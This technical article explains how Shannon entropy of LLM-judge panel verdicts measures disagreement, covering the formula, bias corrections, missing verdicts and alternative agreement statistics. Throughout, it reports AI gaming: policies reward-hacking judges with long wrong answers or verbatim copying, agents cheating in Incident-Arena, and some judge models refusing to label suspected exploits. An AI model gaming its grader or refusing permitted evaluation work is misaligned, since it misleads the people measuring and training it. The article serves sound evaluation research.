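# Shannon entropy of judge verdicts as a measure of disagreement, and what it says about gaming and quality

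## Judges, panels and Shannon entropy

Verdict entropy measures how much several AI models disagree when each of them grades the same piece of work. Suppose five models read an answer to a question about drug dosage, and each marks it accept or reject without seeing the others' verdicts. If four accept it and one rejects it, the verdict entropy is 0.722 bits. If all five accept it, the entropy is 0, and if they split three to two, it is 0.971. People who run evaluations usually have far more outputs than they can read, and verdict entropy gives them one way to choose which ones to read.

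A *judge* is a language model prompted to grade an output, most often the output of another language model. It returns a *verdict* from a fixed set of categories, such as accept or reject, A or B when it compares two answers, or a score from 1 to 5. A person who does the same work is called a human rater. Judges are cheap and can grade large numbers of outputs, so they have become the standard way to grade dialogue, summaries and other work with no single right answer. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) reviews their known defects: a judge may favour an answer because of its position, its verdict may change with the wording of the prompt, and it tends to be overconfident.

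The usual remedy is a *panel*, in which several judges grade the same output separately and the majority verdict stands. A panel is unanimous if all its judges agree and split otherwise. One argument for panels is that they reduce the effect of any one model's quirks. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) used GPT-5.4 Thinking, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 to pass or fail answers one assertion at a time. Gemini was the strictest, and a majority vote keeps one model's strictness from deciding the result. In content moderation, *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) reports that a three-model majority caught more violations than single models did and raised fewer false alarms.

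Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, traces the other part to Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. Under the theorem, a majority becomes more reliable as the jury grows if every voter is right more often than not and the voters err independently. Five independent judges who are each right 80% of the time would give a correct majority about 94% of the time. Independence is a strong assumption, though, and the nine judges Kohli tested shared so many mistakes that they were worth about two independent votes.

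Evaluators add up judges' verdicts to measure how good a model is, and developers use them as a reward to improve it. The model whose outputs the judges grade is called the *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning, the kind of training in which a model tries things and receives a score. OpenAI's *Graders*, a guide to a developer tool that the company is retiring, describes using the same model graders for both purposes. In the experiments in *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o both scored answers on SimpleQA, a test of factual questions, and set the training reward, using the same prompt template. The reward was 1 if GPT-4o called an answer correct and 0 otherwise.

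*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) describes GRPO, a common method that samples several responses to one query and trains the policy on their relative rewards. If every response in the group gets the same reward, the policy learns nothing from that group. If the rewards differ, training favours whatever the higher-scoring responses have in common, which may or may not be quality. Disagreement among judges can also affect the reward. *AgensFlow* (2026) presents a system for coordinating several AI agents. The system averages the scores of judges from different companies and gives a reward less weight when those scores are far apart. It measures the spread with the standard deviation, which suits continuous scores. Entropy is the usual choice for categorical verdicts.

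### The formula

Write p₁, p₂ and so on for the share of the panel that gave each verdict. The Shannon entropy of the panel is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Shannon entropy is calculated by multiplying each verdict's share by the base-2 logarithm of that share, adding up the products, and changing the sign of the total. It is measured in bits.

Shannon entropy is the average surprise of a verdict from one of the five judges, picked at random. If a fraction p of the judges gave a verdict, its surprise is log₂(1/p) bits, so rarer verdicts are more surprising. When the panel votes four to one to accept, the surprise is 0.322 bits for "accept" and 2.322 bits for "reject". The entropy is therefore 0.8 × 0.322 + 0.2 × 2.322, or 0.722 bits.

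| Panel of five | From the majority | From the minority | Verdict entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 1 × 0 = 0 | nothing | 0 bits |
| 4–1 | 0.8 × 0.322 = 0.258 | 0.2 × 2.322 = 0.464 | 0.722 bits |
| 3–2 | 0.6 × 0.737 = 0.442 | 0.4 × 1.322 = 0.529 | 0.971 bits |

Five judges with two possible verdicts can produce entropies of only 0, 0.722 or 0.971 bits. They cannot reach the maximum of 1 bit because that requires an even split. The first dissenter raises the entropy from 0 to 0.722, while the second adds only 0.249. Entropy also doesn't show which verdict the majority gave. Four accepts and one reject give 0.722 bits, and so do one accept and four rejects, although the panel passes the output in the first case and fails it in the second.

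Claude Shannon published the formula in 1948, in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, while studying how much information a source of messages produces. He wanted a measure of uncertainty about an outcome, and he required it to meet three conditions. It should vary continuously with the probabilities. When all outcomes are equally likely, it should rise with their number. If a choice splits into two successive choices, the uncertainty of the whole should be the weighted sum of the uncertainties of the parts. He proved that only −Σ p log p, up to a choice of unit, meets all three.

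The condition about successive choices is the least obvious, but a panel of six judges can illustrate it. Suppose three accept, two reject and one is unsure. Separating accept from the other two verdicts splits the panel evenly, which gives an entropy of 1 bit. Separating reject from unsure splits the other three judges two to one, which gives 0.918 bits, weighted by one half because it involves only half the panel. The total is 1.459 bits, the same as the formula gives for all three verdicts at once.

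Shannon did not lean on this derivation. He wrote that it chiefly lent "a certain plausibility" to his definitions, and that their real justification would lie in their implications. The same caution suits judges. The theorem settles what form a measure of spread should take, given his conditions, but whether a high value says anything about the graded output is a matter for experiment. (Shannon's p is also a probability, whereas a panel supplies only the observed shares of a few votes, which makes the entropy of a small panel a rough estimate.)

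### From labelling words to grading answers

Entropy came to be used with committees of classifiers because tagging text by hand was expensive. In the 1990s, a program that tagged words as nouns, verbs and so on had to learn from text that people had already tagged. Dagan and Engelson (1995), in *Committee-Based Sampling for Training Probabilistic Classifiers*, had the program choose which text people should tag next. They used the labels collected so far to draw several slightly different versions of the tagger at random, which formed a committee. Each member tagged a new, unlabelled example, and the more the committee's votes were spread out, the likelier the program was to ask for the correct label. Researchers call this general approach active learning.

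A year later, in *Minimizing Manual Annotation Cost In Supervised Training From Corpora*, Engelson and Dagan called the spread "vote entropy" and compared several rules for acting on it, including one that requests a label whenever the entropy passes a fixed threshold. Training on everything took examples containing 98,000 ambiguous words (words with more than one possible tag) to reach 92.6% accuracy. When the committee chose the examples, 18,000 to 25,000 ambiguous words were enough. The rules performed about equally well, including the simplest, which used two taggers and requested a label whenever they disagreed.

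In this setting, high entropy was useful because it marked examples the tagger could learn from. Nobody took it as a sign that a sentence was badly written or had been tampered with. This reading made sense because the committee members were versions of one model and differed most where the training data were thin. A split vote therefore pointed to a gap in the tagger's training, which a correct label helped to fill.

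*Committee-Based Sample Selection for Probabilistic Classifiers* (Argamon-Engelson and Dagan, 1999) uses coloured coins to show that vote entropy measures disagreement between models, not how unsure each model is. Four models estimate the chance that a red coin lands heads at 0.55, 0.55, 0.60 and 0.60. Each model is close to undecided, but all four predict heads, so the vote entropy is 0. For a blue coin the estimates are 0.45, 0.45, 0.55 and 0.55. Each model is about as unsure as before, but the vote is split two against two, so the entropy is at its maximum. This behaviour is right for choosing what to label, because more flips of the red coin would probably not change the prediction. It is less welcome on a panel of judges, because five judges who each barely accept an answer produce the same 0 bits as five who accept it without hesitation.

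Researchers have since applied the measure to AI judges with little change to the formula. Kohli groups items by the entropy of a nine-judge panel's verdicts, and computes the same quantity for the 100 human raters who labelled each item. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) applies entropy to a single judge that answers the same question many times, with A, B and tie as possible outcomes. Ba and colleagues credit vote entropy to Dagan and Engelson, and use it as a baseline for ranking panel verdicts by how likely they are to be wrong.

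In that last use, high entropy marks verdicts to distrust, whereas the 1995 committee used it to find examples worth learning from. The committee's justification does not automatically apply here, because judges from different companies are not random draws from one model. They can disagree because one is stricter than another, as Gemini was in *Office Comprehension Benchmark*, and supplying the correct answer to one item would not remove that difference. New measurements are needed to show whether split verdicts are wrong more often than unanimous ones.

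### Three questions about one number

Some evaluators also hope that entropy can warn them when an output has fooled a judge. *Gaming* means winning a favourable verdict through something the judge rewards but the evaluators did not mean to reward. It need not be deliberate. A person might plant a sentence in an essay to sway the judge, but a policy might also fall into a habit during training because the judge rewards it. *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* gives an example of the second case, in which a weak judge may mark very long wrong answers as correct and so reward a policy trained on its verdicts for length. Developers call this reward hacking, or "grader hacking" in OpenAI's guide. Gaming is a broader term because it also covers outputs from models that never trained on any judge's verdicts.

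An evaluator who sees an entropy of 0.722 bits may want to know whether the judges disagree, whether the panel's verdict is wrong, or whether the output exploited a judge.

Entropy measures disagreement directly because it is computed only from the votes. Whether the verdict is wrong depends on the dosage in the answer. The four judges who accepted it may be right and the fifth pedantic, or the fifth may be the only one that caught a misplaced decimal point, but the votes are identical either way. Finding out requires an outside check, meaning evidence of correctness that does not come from the judges, such as a known answer, a test suite or an expert's review. Entropy may still help predict the result of that check, since split panels in Kohli's data were wrong more often than unanimous ones. But Ba and colleagues point out that a unanimous panel has an entropy of 0 whether it is right or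 wrong.

Whether an answer exploited a judge depends on why the judge voted as it did, not on whether the answer is correct. A wrong answer can win votes without gaming anyone if the judges do not know the pharmacology, and a confident tone can win a vote for a correct answer. Entropy does not distinguish these cases either. If a bad answer contains a trick that works on one of five judges, the panel rejects it four to one and the entropy is 0.722 bits, the same as for a good answer that one harsh judge rejects. If the trick works on all five, the entropy is 0.

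Researchers who study exploitation in training therefore add a second source of grades. OpenAI advises developers to compare the model grader's scores with those of human experts, since a policy that has hacked its grader will score well with the grader and badly with the experts. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the training judge checks each response against a list of criteria, and the policy's reward is the weighted share of criteria met. Every 20 training steps, a stronger judge from a different model family grades the same responses again. If one judge is merely harsher, the gap between their scores stays constant. A gap that widens during training is the sign of hacking, and the entropy of a single output's verdicts could not show it.

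## Calculating entropy from a panel's verdicts

Judges reply in text, which has to be turned into verdicts before the votes can be counted. A short program usually does this by searching for "accept" or "reject", or for a number after the word "Score". Mistakes at this step affect the entropy. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), a study of whether models drop their answers when a user pushes back, describes one. A judge labelled a small model's answers to trivia questions CORRECT, INCORRECT, RETRACTED or UNCLEAR, and the program searched each reply for "CORRECT" first. Since "INCORRECT" contains that string, the program recorded every INCORRECT verdict as CORRECT. The totals were 190 correct, 10 retracted and none incorrect, although the researchers had already read transcripts in which the model got an answer wrong. Searching for whole words, and for INCORRECT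 first, fixed the problem.

That experiment used one judge. If the same program read a panel's replies, it would record every three-to-two split as a unanimous acceptance with an entropy of 0. A simple safeguard is to count each judge's verdicts over the whole dataset before calculating entropy, and check for categories that never occur.

### Missing verdicts

Some replies contain no usable verdict. The judge may refuse, run out of space before the score, or write the score in words the program doesn't recognise. Dropping such replies does little harm if they are rare and fall evenly across the outputs. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) checked this for seven judges that had to return a whole number from 1 to 10. Each judge failed on fewer than 3% of inputs, and each kind of failure was about as common on altered inputs as on the originals.

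Refusals can be far more common than that. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on repairing broken production software, then had four judges label the 3,000 attempts as honest, suspicious or exploit-level to see how often the agents had tried to cheat. Only 2,272 attempts received labels from all four judges. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to label 696 attempts, Claude Opus 5 refused 138, GPT-6 Astra refused 11 and Gemini 3.8 Flash refused none.

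These refusals were not random. Opus 5.5 labelled only 30 of the 728 attempts that lacked at least one label, so at least 108 of Opus 5's 138 refusals were on attempts that Opus 5.5 had also left unlabelled. If the two models had refused independently, the overlap would have been about 32. Something in those attempts evidently led both models to refuse, and any agreement figure covers only the remaining 2,272 attempts, where it is less common. If the models refused because the behaviour looked like hacking, the sample is missing some of the attempts the judges were meant to find.

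Missing scores can also be a sign of gaming. *Scrutinizing the Scrutinizer* (Nagori, 2026) studied retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model answers questions from documents retrieved by a search. The training rewarded easily computed word-level proxies for the qualities that judges score, and some policies learned to copy their documents word for word. RAGAS Faithfulness, an automatic measure of how well an answer sticks to its documents, returned no score for 28–41% of answers from the policies that copied heavily, compared with 4–7% of the untrained models' answers to the same questions.

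An evaluator who looked only at the average score would have missed the copying, because a judge without a reference answer would rate copied text as highly faithful. But the copying hurt accuracy. On PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research, policies from the study's own training set-up stated the right answer 21% of the time, compared with 51% for the untrained models. RAGAS is a single scorer, so its missing scores would not change a panel's entropy unless it were one of the judges. On a panel, the same gaps would leave fewer verdicts on the outputs that most needed checking.

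The evaluator needs a rule for missing verdicts, and the choice of rule changes the entropy. Suppose three judges accept an answer, one rejects it and one refuses to grade it.

| Treatment of the refusal | Votes | Verdict entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it out | 3–1 | 0.811 bits |
| Count it as a rejection | 3–2 | 0.971 bits |
| Give it a category of its own | 3–1–1 | 1.371 bits |

Leaving the refusal out is the most natural choice if the entropy is meant to measure disagreement about the answer, since the fifth judge expressed no view of it. Ba and colleagues do something similar when they average over whichever judges are available for an item. However, a refusal can then change the entropy even when no judge's opinion has changed. If the judge who would have cast the only rejection refuses, a four-to-one panel becomes a unanimous panel of four, and its entropy drops from 0.722 to 0. If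 one of the accepting judges refuses instead, the entropy rises to 0.811. It therefore makes sense to store the number of missing verdicts next to the entropy, and to treat a high number of them as a reason for review in itself.

It also helps to record why each verdict is missing. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026), a benchmark of how far a judge's verdict depends on the wording of its instructions, records refusals separately from replies that its program could not read. A better parser may recover a verdict from an unreadable reply, but not from a refusal. *No-Harm-Jury* (Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa, 2026), whose five judges score medical answers for harm, retries with simpler reply formats and converts the results back to its usual scale. In the same study, 151 medical answers came back empty before any judge saw them. All 151 came from two of the three question sets, so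 excluding them shrank only those two.

### Scales with different numbers of categories

The entropy is calculated from the share of votes each verdict receives. Its maximum is log₂ K, where K is the number of verdicts the judges could choose from. This is 1 bit for accept or reject, 1.585 bits for A, B or tie, and 2.322 bits for scores from 1 to 5. Dividing the entropy by log₂ K gives a normalised entropy between 0 and 1.

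K should be the number of categories the judges can choose from. If K were the number they used, it would vary between outputs, and a panel split evenly between two scores would get the same normalized entropy of 1 as a panel split evenly across all five.

Normalised entropy still depends on the number of options and the size of the panel. A three-to-two split has a normalised entropy of 0.971 when the choice is accept or reject, but 0.418 when the judges split between two scores on a five-point scale, although the only difference is the number of options nobody chose. Small panels may also be unable to reach 1. If three judges each give a different score on a five-point scale, the normalised entropy is only log₂ 3 / log₂ 5, or 0.683. When every output in an evaluation is scored on the same scale, normalising divides every entropy by the same constant and does not change the ranking.

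### Why small panels give low values

Entropy calculated from a few votes is too low on average. If three judges have no idea whether an answer is right and each flip a fair coin, the true entropy of each verdict is 1 bit. All three verdicts match a quarter of the time, which gives a calculated entropy of 0, and the panel splits two to one the rest of the time, which gives 0.918 bits. The average calculated entropy is therefore 0.75 × 0.918, or 0.689 bits.

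The odd number of judges is only part of the reason. Entropy is a concave function, meaning its curve bends downward, so when chance moves the observed shares to either side of the true ones, the underestimates of entropy outweigh the overestimates. This also happens when the true split is uneven. If each of five judges independently has a 20% chance of rejecting an answer, the true entropy is 0.722 bits, but about a third of such panels will be unanimous and have a measured entropy of 0.

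The usual remedy is the Miller–Madow correction, which dates from the 1950s. It adds a term that depends on n, the number of votes, and m, the number of categories that received at least one vote:

corrected H = H + (m − 1) / (2n ln 2)

For coin-flipping judges the correction repairs the average rather well.

| Judges | Average measured entropy | Average after correction | True entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
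| 3 | 0.689 | 0.869 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.832 | 0.968 | 1 |
| 9 | 0.914 | 0.994 | 1 |

The correction is much less useful for any single output, which is what an evaluator has to decide about. It raises the entropy of a split panel of three from 0.918 to 1.159 bits, above the 1-bit maximum for two categories. A unanimous panel uses only one category (m = 1), so the correction adds nothing and the entropy stays at 0, although the shortfall is greatest for unanimous panels. With two categories and a fixed number of judges, every split panel gains the same amount, so the order of the outputs cannot change. When missing verdicts leave panels of different sizes, the correction could in principle help, but it can also make the comparison worse. For example, it widens the gap between a three-to-one and a four-to-one split from 0.089 to 0.125 bits.

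The formula also assumes that the votes are independent. Kohli's nine judges shared so many mistakes that they were equivalent to about two independent votes, so they would need a larger correction than the formula gives for n = 9.

The measured entropy exactly describes how these five judges voted today, but it is biased when the evaluator uses it to estimate something broader, such as how the same judges would vote if asked again or how other judges would vote.

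### Scores that have an order

Entropy depends only on how many judges chose each category, not on how far apart their scores are. Five judges who give an essay 3, 3, 3, 4 and 4 have a verdict entropy of 0.971 bits, and so do five who give it 1, 1, 1, 5 and 5, although the second panel disagrees much more strongly about the essay's quality. The variance (the average squared distance from the mean score) reflects this difference. It is 0.24 for the first panel and 3.84 for the second.

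One way to deal with this is to report the variance or range alongside the entropy. Another is to convert the scores to pass or fail first. If the pass mark is 3, the judges who gave 3s and 4s unanimously pass the essay, and the other panel fails it three to two. If the pass mark is 4, both panels split three to two again. A cut-off helps only if it matches a decision somebody will actually make.

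Continuous scores must be grouped into bands before their entropy is a useful measure of disagreement. The judges in *No-Harm-Jury* rate each kind of harm from 0 to 1. If five of them gave 0.10, 0.11, 0.12, 0.13 and 0.14, the entropy of the raw scores would be 2.322 bits, the maximum for five votes, even though the judges nearly agree. Once the scores are grouped, the entropy depends a good deal on where the bands begin. Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa call any score of 0.4 or higher critical, so 0.39 and 0.41 fall in different bands.

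Their judges also used the scale very differently. Gemma3-27B's social-harm scores averaged 2.08 times the panel's mean, while Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's informational-harm scores averaged 0.40 times the mean. Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa combine the scores by taking the median, which limits the influence of one extreme judge. Entropy lacks this protection, so a judge that habitually scores one band higher than the others will repeatedly split the panel.

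### Doubt within judges and disagreement between them

A verdict doesn't show how much probability the judge gave it. A language model writes by assigning a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), so a judge that answers "yes" may have given "yes" a probability of 0.99 or of 0.55. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) proves that two assessments with different entropies can produce the same score. For example, two judges might both return a 4 when one put 95% of its probability on 4 and the other put 40% on 4 and 30% each on 3 and 5.

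Wang and colleagues addressed a different problem, which is that judges sometimes score one answer lower than another and then prefer it in a direct comparison. Their method keeps the judge's probabilities for each score, asks for scores on a finer scale, and reports the probability-weighted average. With Llama-3.1-70B as the judge, this cut the rate of such contradictions from 23.32% to 14.89%. For a panel, an evaluator can use the same probabilities to separate two sources of entropy that a vote count combines.

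Write pⱼ(k) for the probability that judge j gives to verdict k, and p̄(k) for the average of those probabilities over all the judges. The total entropy of the panel is the entropy of the average:

H(p̄) = −Σₖ p̄(k) log₂ p̄(k)

Because p̄(k) is an average over judges, the total is also the average over judges of −Σₖ pⱼ(k) log₂ p̄(k). The logarithm can then be broken in two:

−log₂ p̄(k) = −log₂ pⱼ(k) + log₂ [pⱼ(k) / p̄(k)]

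Putting this back gives

H(p̄) = average of H(pⱼ) + average of Σₖ pⱼ(k) log₂ [pⱼ(k) / p̄(k)]

The average of H(pⱼ) measures how unsure a typical judge is of its own verdict. The other term, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far the judges' probabilities lie from the panel's average. It is never negative, and it equals 0 only when all the judges have the same probabilities.

Here is the split for three panels of five that all have the same total.

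| Judges' probabilities of "yes" | Within judges | Between judges | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.971 | 0 | 0.971 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.15, 0.15 | 0.525 | 0.446 | 0.971 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.971 | 0.971 |

These panels call for different responses. When every judge is 60% sure, the question is hard or vague for all of them, and another judge of the same kind would probably be unsure too. When three judges are certain of yes and two are certain of no, either at least one judge is confidently wrong or the judges are applying different standards. Reading their explanations may show which.

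Verdict entropy, as evaluators normally calculate it, cannot separate disagreement between judges from uncertainty within each judge. The calculation uses one verdict per judge and so treats each judge as certain. This makes the within-judge term 0, and all the entropy looks like disagreement. The result for the undecided panel then depends on how each judge is set to choose its verdict. If each judge always returns its more likely verdict, the entropy is 0, as with Argamon-Engelson and Dagan's red coin. If each judge instead draws its verdict at random according to its probabilities, the panel splits 91% of the time, and an evaluator could easily mistake the judges' uncertainty for disagreement.

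There are two ways to recover the missing term. One is to read the probabilities directly. Ba and colleagues do this by taking the probabilities of the tokens that stand for each verdict and rescaling them to add up to 1. This method requires access to the probabilities and assumes they are accurate, so an overconfident judge will contribute too little uncertainty.

The other way is to ask each judge the same question several times. *JudgeSense* gave each of its 880 items to a judge four times, twice under each of two wordings of the instructions. Disagreement between two runs of the same wording is the judge's own noise, and any extra disagreement between the wordings is the effect of rewording.

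Across 25 judges, Bellibatlu and colleagues found that rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks in the benchmark. The loss was greatest, by a factor of about three, when judges scored the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5. They warn that the subtraction can mislead, because a judge that often contradicts itself on identical prompts has little agreement to lose, so it can seem unaffected by rewording. They do not interpret results for any judge that agrees with itself less than 90% of the time on a task.

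A panel's within-judge term depends on what the evaluator varies. Repeating one prompt captures only the noise in a judge's replies. Five judges who all read the same instructions may agree because the answer is clearly good, or because the wording biases them all toward the same verdict.

### Other measures for a single output

Researchers usually call the total in the table above, which is the entropy of the averaged probabilities, *predictive entropy*. It is high both when the judges are unsure and when they confidently disagree, so it is high for an undecided panel that a vote count may miss. In a more elaborate version, Ba and colleagues replace each judge's probability with a prediction based on the other judges' responses to that item before averaging. They then separately measure how badly each judge's actual probability fits the prediction.

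*Gini impurity*, a simpler alternative, is 1 − Σ pᵢ², the chance that two verdicts drawn at random from the panel, with replacement, will differ. With five judges, it always ranks panels in the same order as entropy, so the choice between them doesn't matter. The rankings can differ for larger panels with three or more categories, because entropy gives more weight to rare verdicts. For example, a panel of seven that votes 5–1–1 has a higher entropy than one that votes 4–3 (1.149 bits against 0.985) but a lower Gini impurity (0.449 against 0.490).

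Vote shares also leave out the judges' track records. In 1979 Dawid and Skene published a method for combining labels from fallible annotators when the right answers are unknown. It estimates how often each annotator confuses one category with another, mostly from how the annotators' labels agree and differ across many items. It then uses those error rates to calculate a probability for each possible true answer on each item. The entropy of those probabilities, the *Dawid–Skene posterior entropy*, measures uncertainty about the true answer, given the votes.

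The table compares the measures for accept-or-reject panels, assuming that good and bad answers are equally common and that the method estimates every judge is right 80% of the time.

| Votes | Verdict entropy | Gini impurity | Dawid–Skene posterior entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 0 | 0 | 0.011 |
| 4–1 | 0.722 | 0.32 | 0.115 |
| 3–2 | 0.971 | 0.48 | 0.722 |
| 30–20 | 0.971 | 0.48 | below 0.001 |

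Verdict entropy depends only on the proportion of judges giving each verdict, so it is the same for fifty judges who split 30–20 as for five who split 3–2. But if each judge is independently right 80% of the time, a ten-vote majority is almost certainly correct, and the posterior entropy is close to zero. Such judges would very rarely split 30–20, so a real panel that did would be good evidence that the assumptions were wrong.

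When judges differ in accuracy, the minority can be more likely to be right than the majority. If three judges who are each right 60% of the time accept an answer and two who are each right 95% of the time reject it, the odds are more than 100 to 1 that the answer is bad. The posterior entropy is then about 0.08 bits.

This property is attractive, but it depends on judges erring independently once the true answer is fixed. When judges share a mistake, the method treats each repetition as independent evidence. Without an answer key, it also estimates each judge's reliability largely from agreement with the other judges, so a judge who is often alone in being right can be rated poorly. Plain verdict entropy doesn't estimate the true answer, so it doesn't need the independence assumption. Ba and colleagues use predictive and Dawid–Skene entropy as baselines alongside vote entropy.

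### Measures for a whole dataset

The best-known agreement statistics give one value for a whole set of outputs. *Cohen's kappa*, which compares two raters, is the share of items on which they agree minus the share expected by chance, divided by the largest possible value of that difference. The chance share is calculated from how often each rater uses each category. Kappa is 1 when the raters agree on every item and 0 when they agree only as often as chance would predict.

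In *Incident-Arena*, for example, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, acting as judges, labelled 20.2% and 68.3% of the attempts suspicious or worse, respectively. They chose the same label for 51.0% of attempts. Judges who applied labels at random in those proportions would have matched on 38.4%, so kappa is (0.510 − 0.384) / (1 − 0.384), or about 0.20, which is low. But the two judges also gave each attempt a suspicion score, and the rank correlation between their scores was 0.854, the highest of any pair. They largely agreed on which attempts were more suspicious than others but used different thresholds for the labels. Kappa and verdict entropy cannot show this when they are calculated from the labels.

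Unlike entropy, kappa discounts agreement expected by chance, so the two measures can give opposite impressions. Suppose two judges each accept 95% of answers and agree on 91% of them. They split on the other 9%, so the average verdict entropy is 0.09 bits, which looks like strong agreement. But they would agree on 90.5% by chance alone, so kappa is only about 0.05. The judges agree mostly because both accept nearly everything, and they rarely reject the same answers.

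*Krippendorff's alpha* extends the idea to any number of judges. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It can be calculated when some verdicts are missing, and it can give more weight to a gap of four points than to a gap of one. Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa cite a study by Nasser that found an alpha of 0.042 between language models used as judges, even though each model was consistent with itself. In terms of the split above, there was a great deal of disagreement between the judges and little doubt within each one.

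Quadratic-weighted kappa adapts kappa to ordered scores by making the penalty for a disagreement grow with the square of the distance between the two scores. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German public law exams, uses it with three judges who mark essays from 0 to 100. The judges agreed more closely on each model's average over 81 essays than on individual essays, because much of the variation between essays cancels out in the average. A panel can therefore be good enough to rank models even when its marks for individual essays are quite uncertain.

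The main advantage of verdict entropy over all of these figures is that it has a value for every output, so an evaluator can use it to choose which outputs to read.

### Entropy across one judge's verdicts

Verdict entropy is easy to confuse with another use of the same formula. If the verdicts are arranged in a grid with a row for each output and a column for each judge, verdict entropy is calculated from the votes in one row. An evaluator can also calculate entropy for a column, using the shares of each verdict that one judge gave over the whole dataset. Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa list "scoring entropy" among their measures of individual judges' behavior, alongside each judge's severity and the number of times it casts the deciding vote.

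The shares that Fu and colleagues report for the 2,272 fully labelled attempts give these column entropies:

| Judge | Honest | Suspicious | Exploit-level | Entropy of the judge's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.0% | 15.0% | 0.0% | 0.61 bits |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 79.8% | 20.2% | 0.0% | 0.73 bits |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 71.6% | 27.4% | 1.0% | 0.92 bits |
| GPT-6 Astra | 31.7% | 65.1% | 3.2% | 1.09 bits |

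GPT-6 Astra has the highest column entropy because it spread its labels most widely. Column entropy does not measure a judge's confidence in its labels or whether it disagreed with the others on a particular attempt. Two judges that each accept half of all answers both have a column entropy of 1 bit, whether they agree on every answer or on none. A judge that accepts everything has a column entropy of 0, but it disagrees with the other judges whenever they reject an answer.

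*JudgeSense* also works with a single judge, but it compares that judge's verdicts on the same item, so it measures stability rather than the spread of labels over a dataset. A judge that gave every summary a 3 would be perfectly stable and have a column entropy of 0, but it couldn't tell good summaries from bad ones.

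## Why judges disagree when nobody is gaming them

Judges can split over an output that contains no trick. The answer may be open to two readings, or one judge may value brevity more than another. An evaluator who suspects a trick has to rule out these causes first, which usually requires measuring something beyond the votes on a single output.

### Answers with more than one defensible verdict

Some items split judges because they have no single right verdict. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, looked for such items in 14 published political science studies that sorted texts into two categories, such as negative campaigning or not. They drew 100 texts from each study and each classified them independently, without discussing hard cases. Thirteen language models then classified the same texts using the same written instructions.

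Nakamura and colleagues measured the models' disagreement with Gini impurity, which runs from 0 to 0.5 when there are two categories. One dissenting model out of 13 gives 0.142, and two give 0.260. In the seven studies where the human coders agreed most, impurity averaged 0.075 on texts that the humans classified unanimously and 0.250 on texts that split them. In the other seven studies, the averages were 0.085 and 0.239.

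The models and the people had trouble with the same texts, which suggests that the texts or the instructions caused the disagreement. Some texts may also be hard, with a right answer that both people and models tend to miss. To test the instructions, the researchers rewrote them for one study, adding clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases. Krippendorff's alpha among the three humans rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and most of the recent models also moved closer to the humans. Two small models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, did worse with the longer instructions. The improvement suggests that vague instructions caused much of the disagreement in that study, but the experiment covered only one of the 14 studies.

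An evaluator can also test for ambiguity by asking each judge for every verdict it considers reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls the result a response set. Response sets distinguish a panel of undecided judges, who would select both options, from a panel whose judges hold firm but opposite views.

Guerdan and colleagues describe human ratings with the same idea:

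O = F(Eθ)

θ is the share of raters who would settle on each response set after careful thought. E is the set of chances that a lapse of attention changes a rater's response set, and F is the set of chances of picking each option from a response set when only one is allowed. O is the resulting distribution of ratings, which is all that most datasets record. If 80% of raters accept an answer, the other 20% may think it plainly bad, or 60% may think it plainly good while 40% find both verdicts reasonable and pick one by coin flip. Guerdan and colleagues prove that even with no lapses, one cannot recover θ from O unless the options can express every response set, for instance by including a "maybe" for raters who find both yes and no reasonable.

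People and models may lean in different directions when they find two options reasonable, so choosing a judge by its agreement with people can miss the best one. Guerdan and colleagues compared five models on online comments that people had rated for toxicity. Each rater had made only a single choice, so the researchers had to assume what share of those who had not chosen "toxic" would also have found that label reasonable. When they assumed 30%, the judge that best matched the majority label made the same toxic-or-not decisions as the raters on 55% of comments, compared with 84% for the best available judge. When they assumed zero, choosing by agreement with the majority label picked the best judge. The size of the problem therefore depends on this share, which ordinary ratings don't record.

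### The same observations, different weights

Judges can agree about the qualities of two answers and still disagree about which is better. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 21 judges to choose the better of two answers, and separately to compare them on 87 attributes such as clarity, detail and correctness. In one example, 19 judges split 8–11 over two answers about home workouts, a verdict entropy of 0.98 bits. All 19 found answer B more specific. All 18 judges who gave the same reply about insight when the answers swapped places found answer A more insightful.

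Cao and colleagues looked for this pattern in 11,524 pairs of answers, selected because at least a third of the judges with a definite preference had backed the less popular answer. Two judges agreed on the winner 49.8% of the time, but on the attributes 84.3% of the time. The low agreement on winners follows almost entirely from the selection, because when 21 judges split anywhere between 14–7 and 11–10, between 48% and 53% of the pairs of judges must agree. The attribute figure is more informative. Across the full collection of 50,013 pairs of answers, judges agreed on 74.0% of winners and 88.2% of attributes, so agreement in the contested pairs was 24 points lower on winners but only 4 points lower on attributes.

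To estimate what each judge cared about, Cao and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that predicts its overall choice from its attribute comparisons:

P(A wins) = σ(b + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + …)

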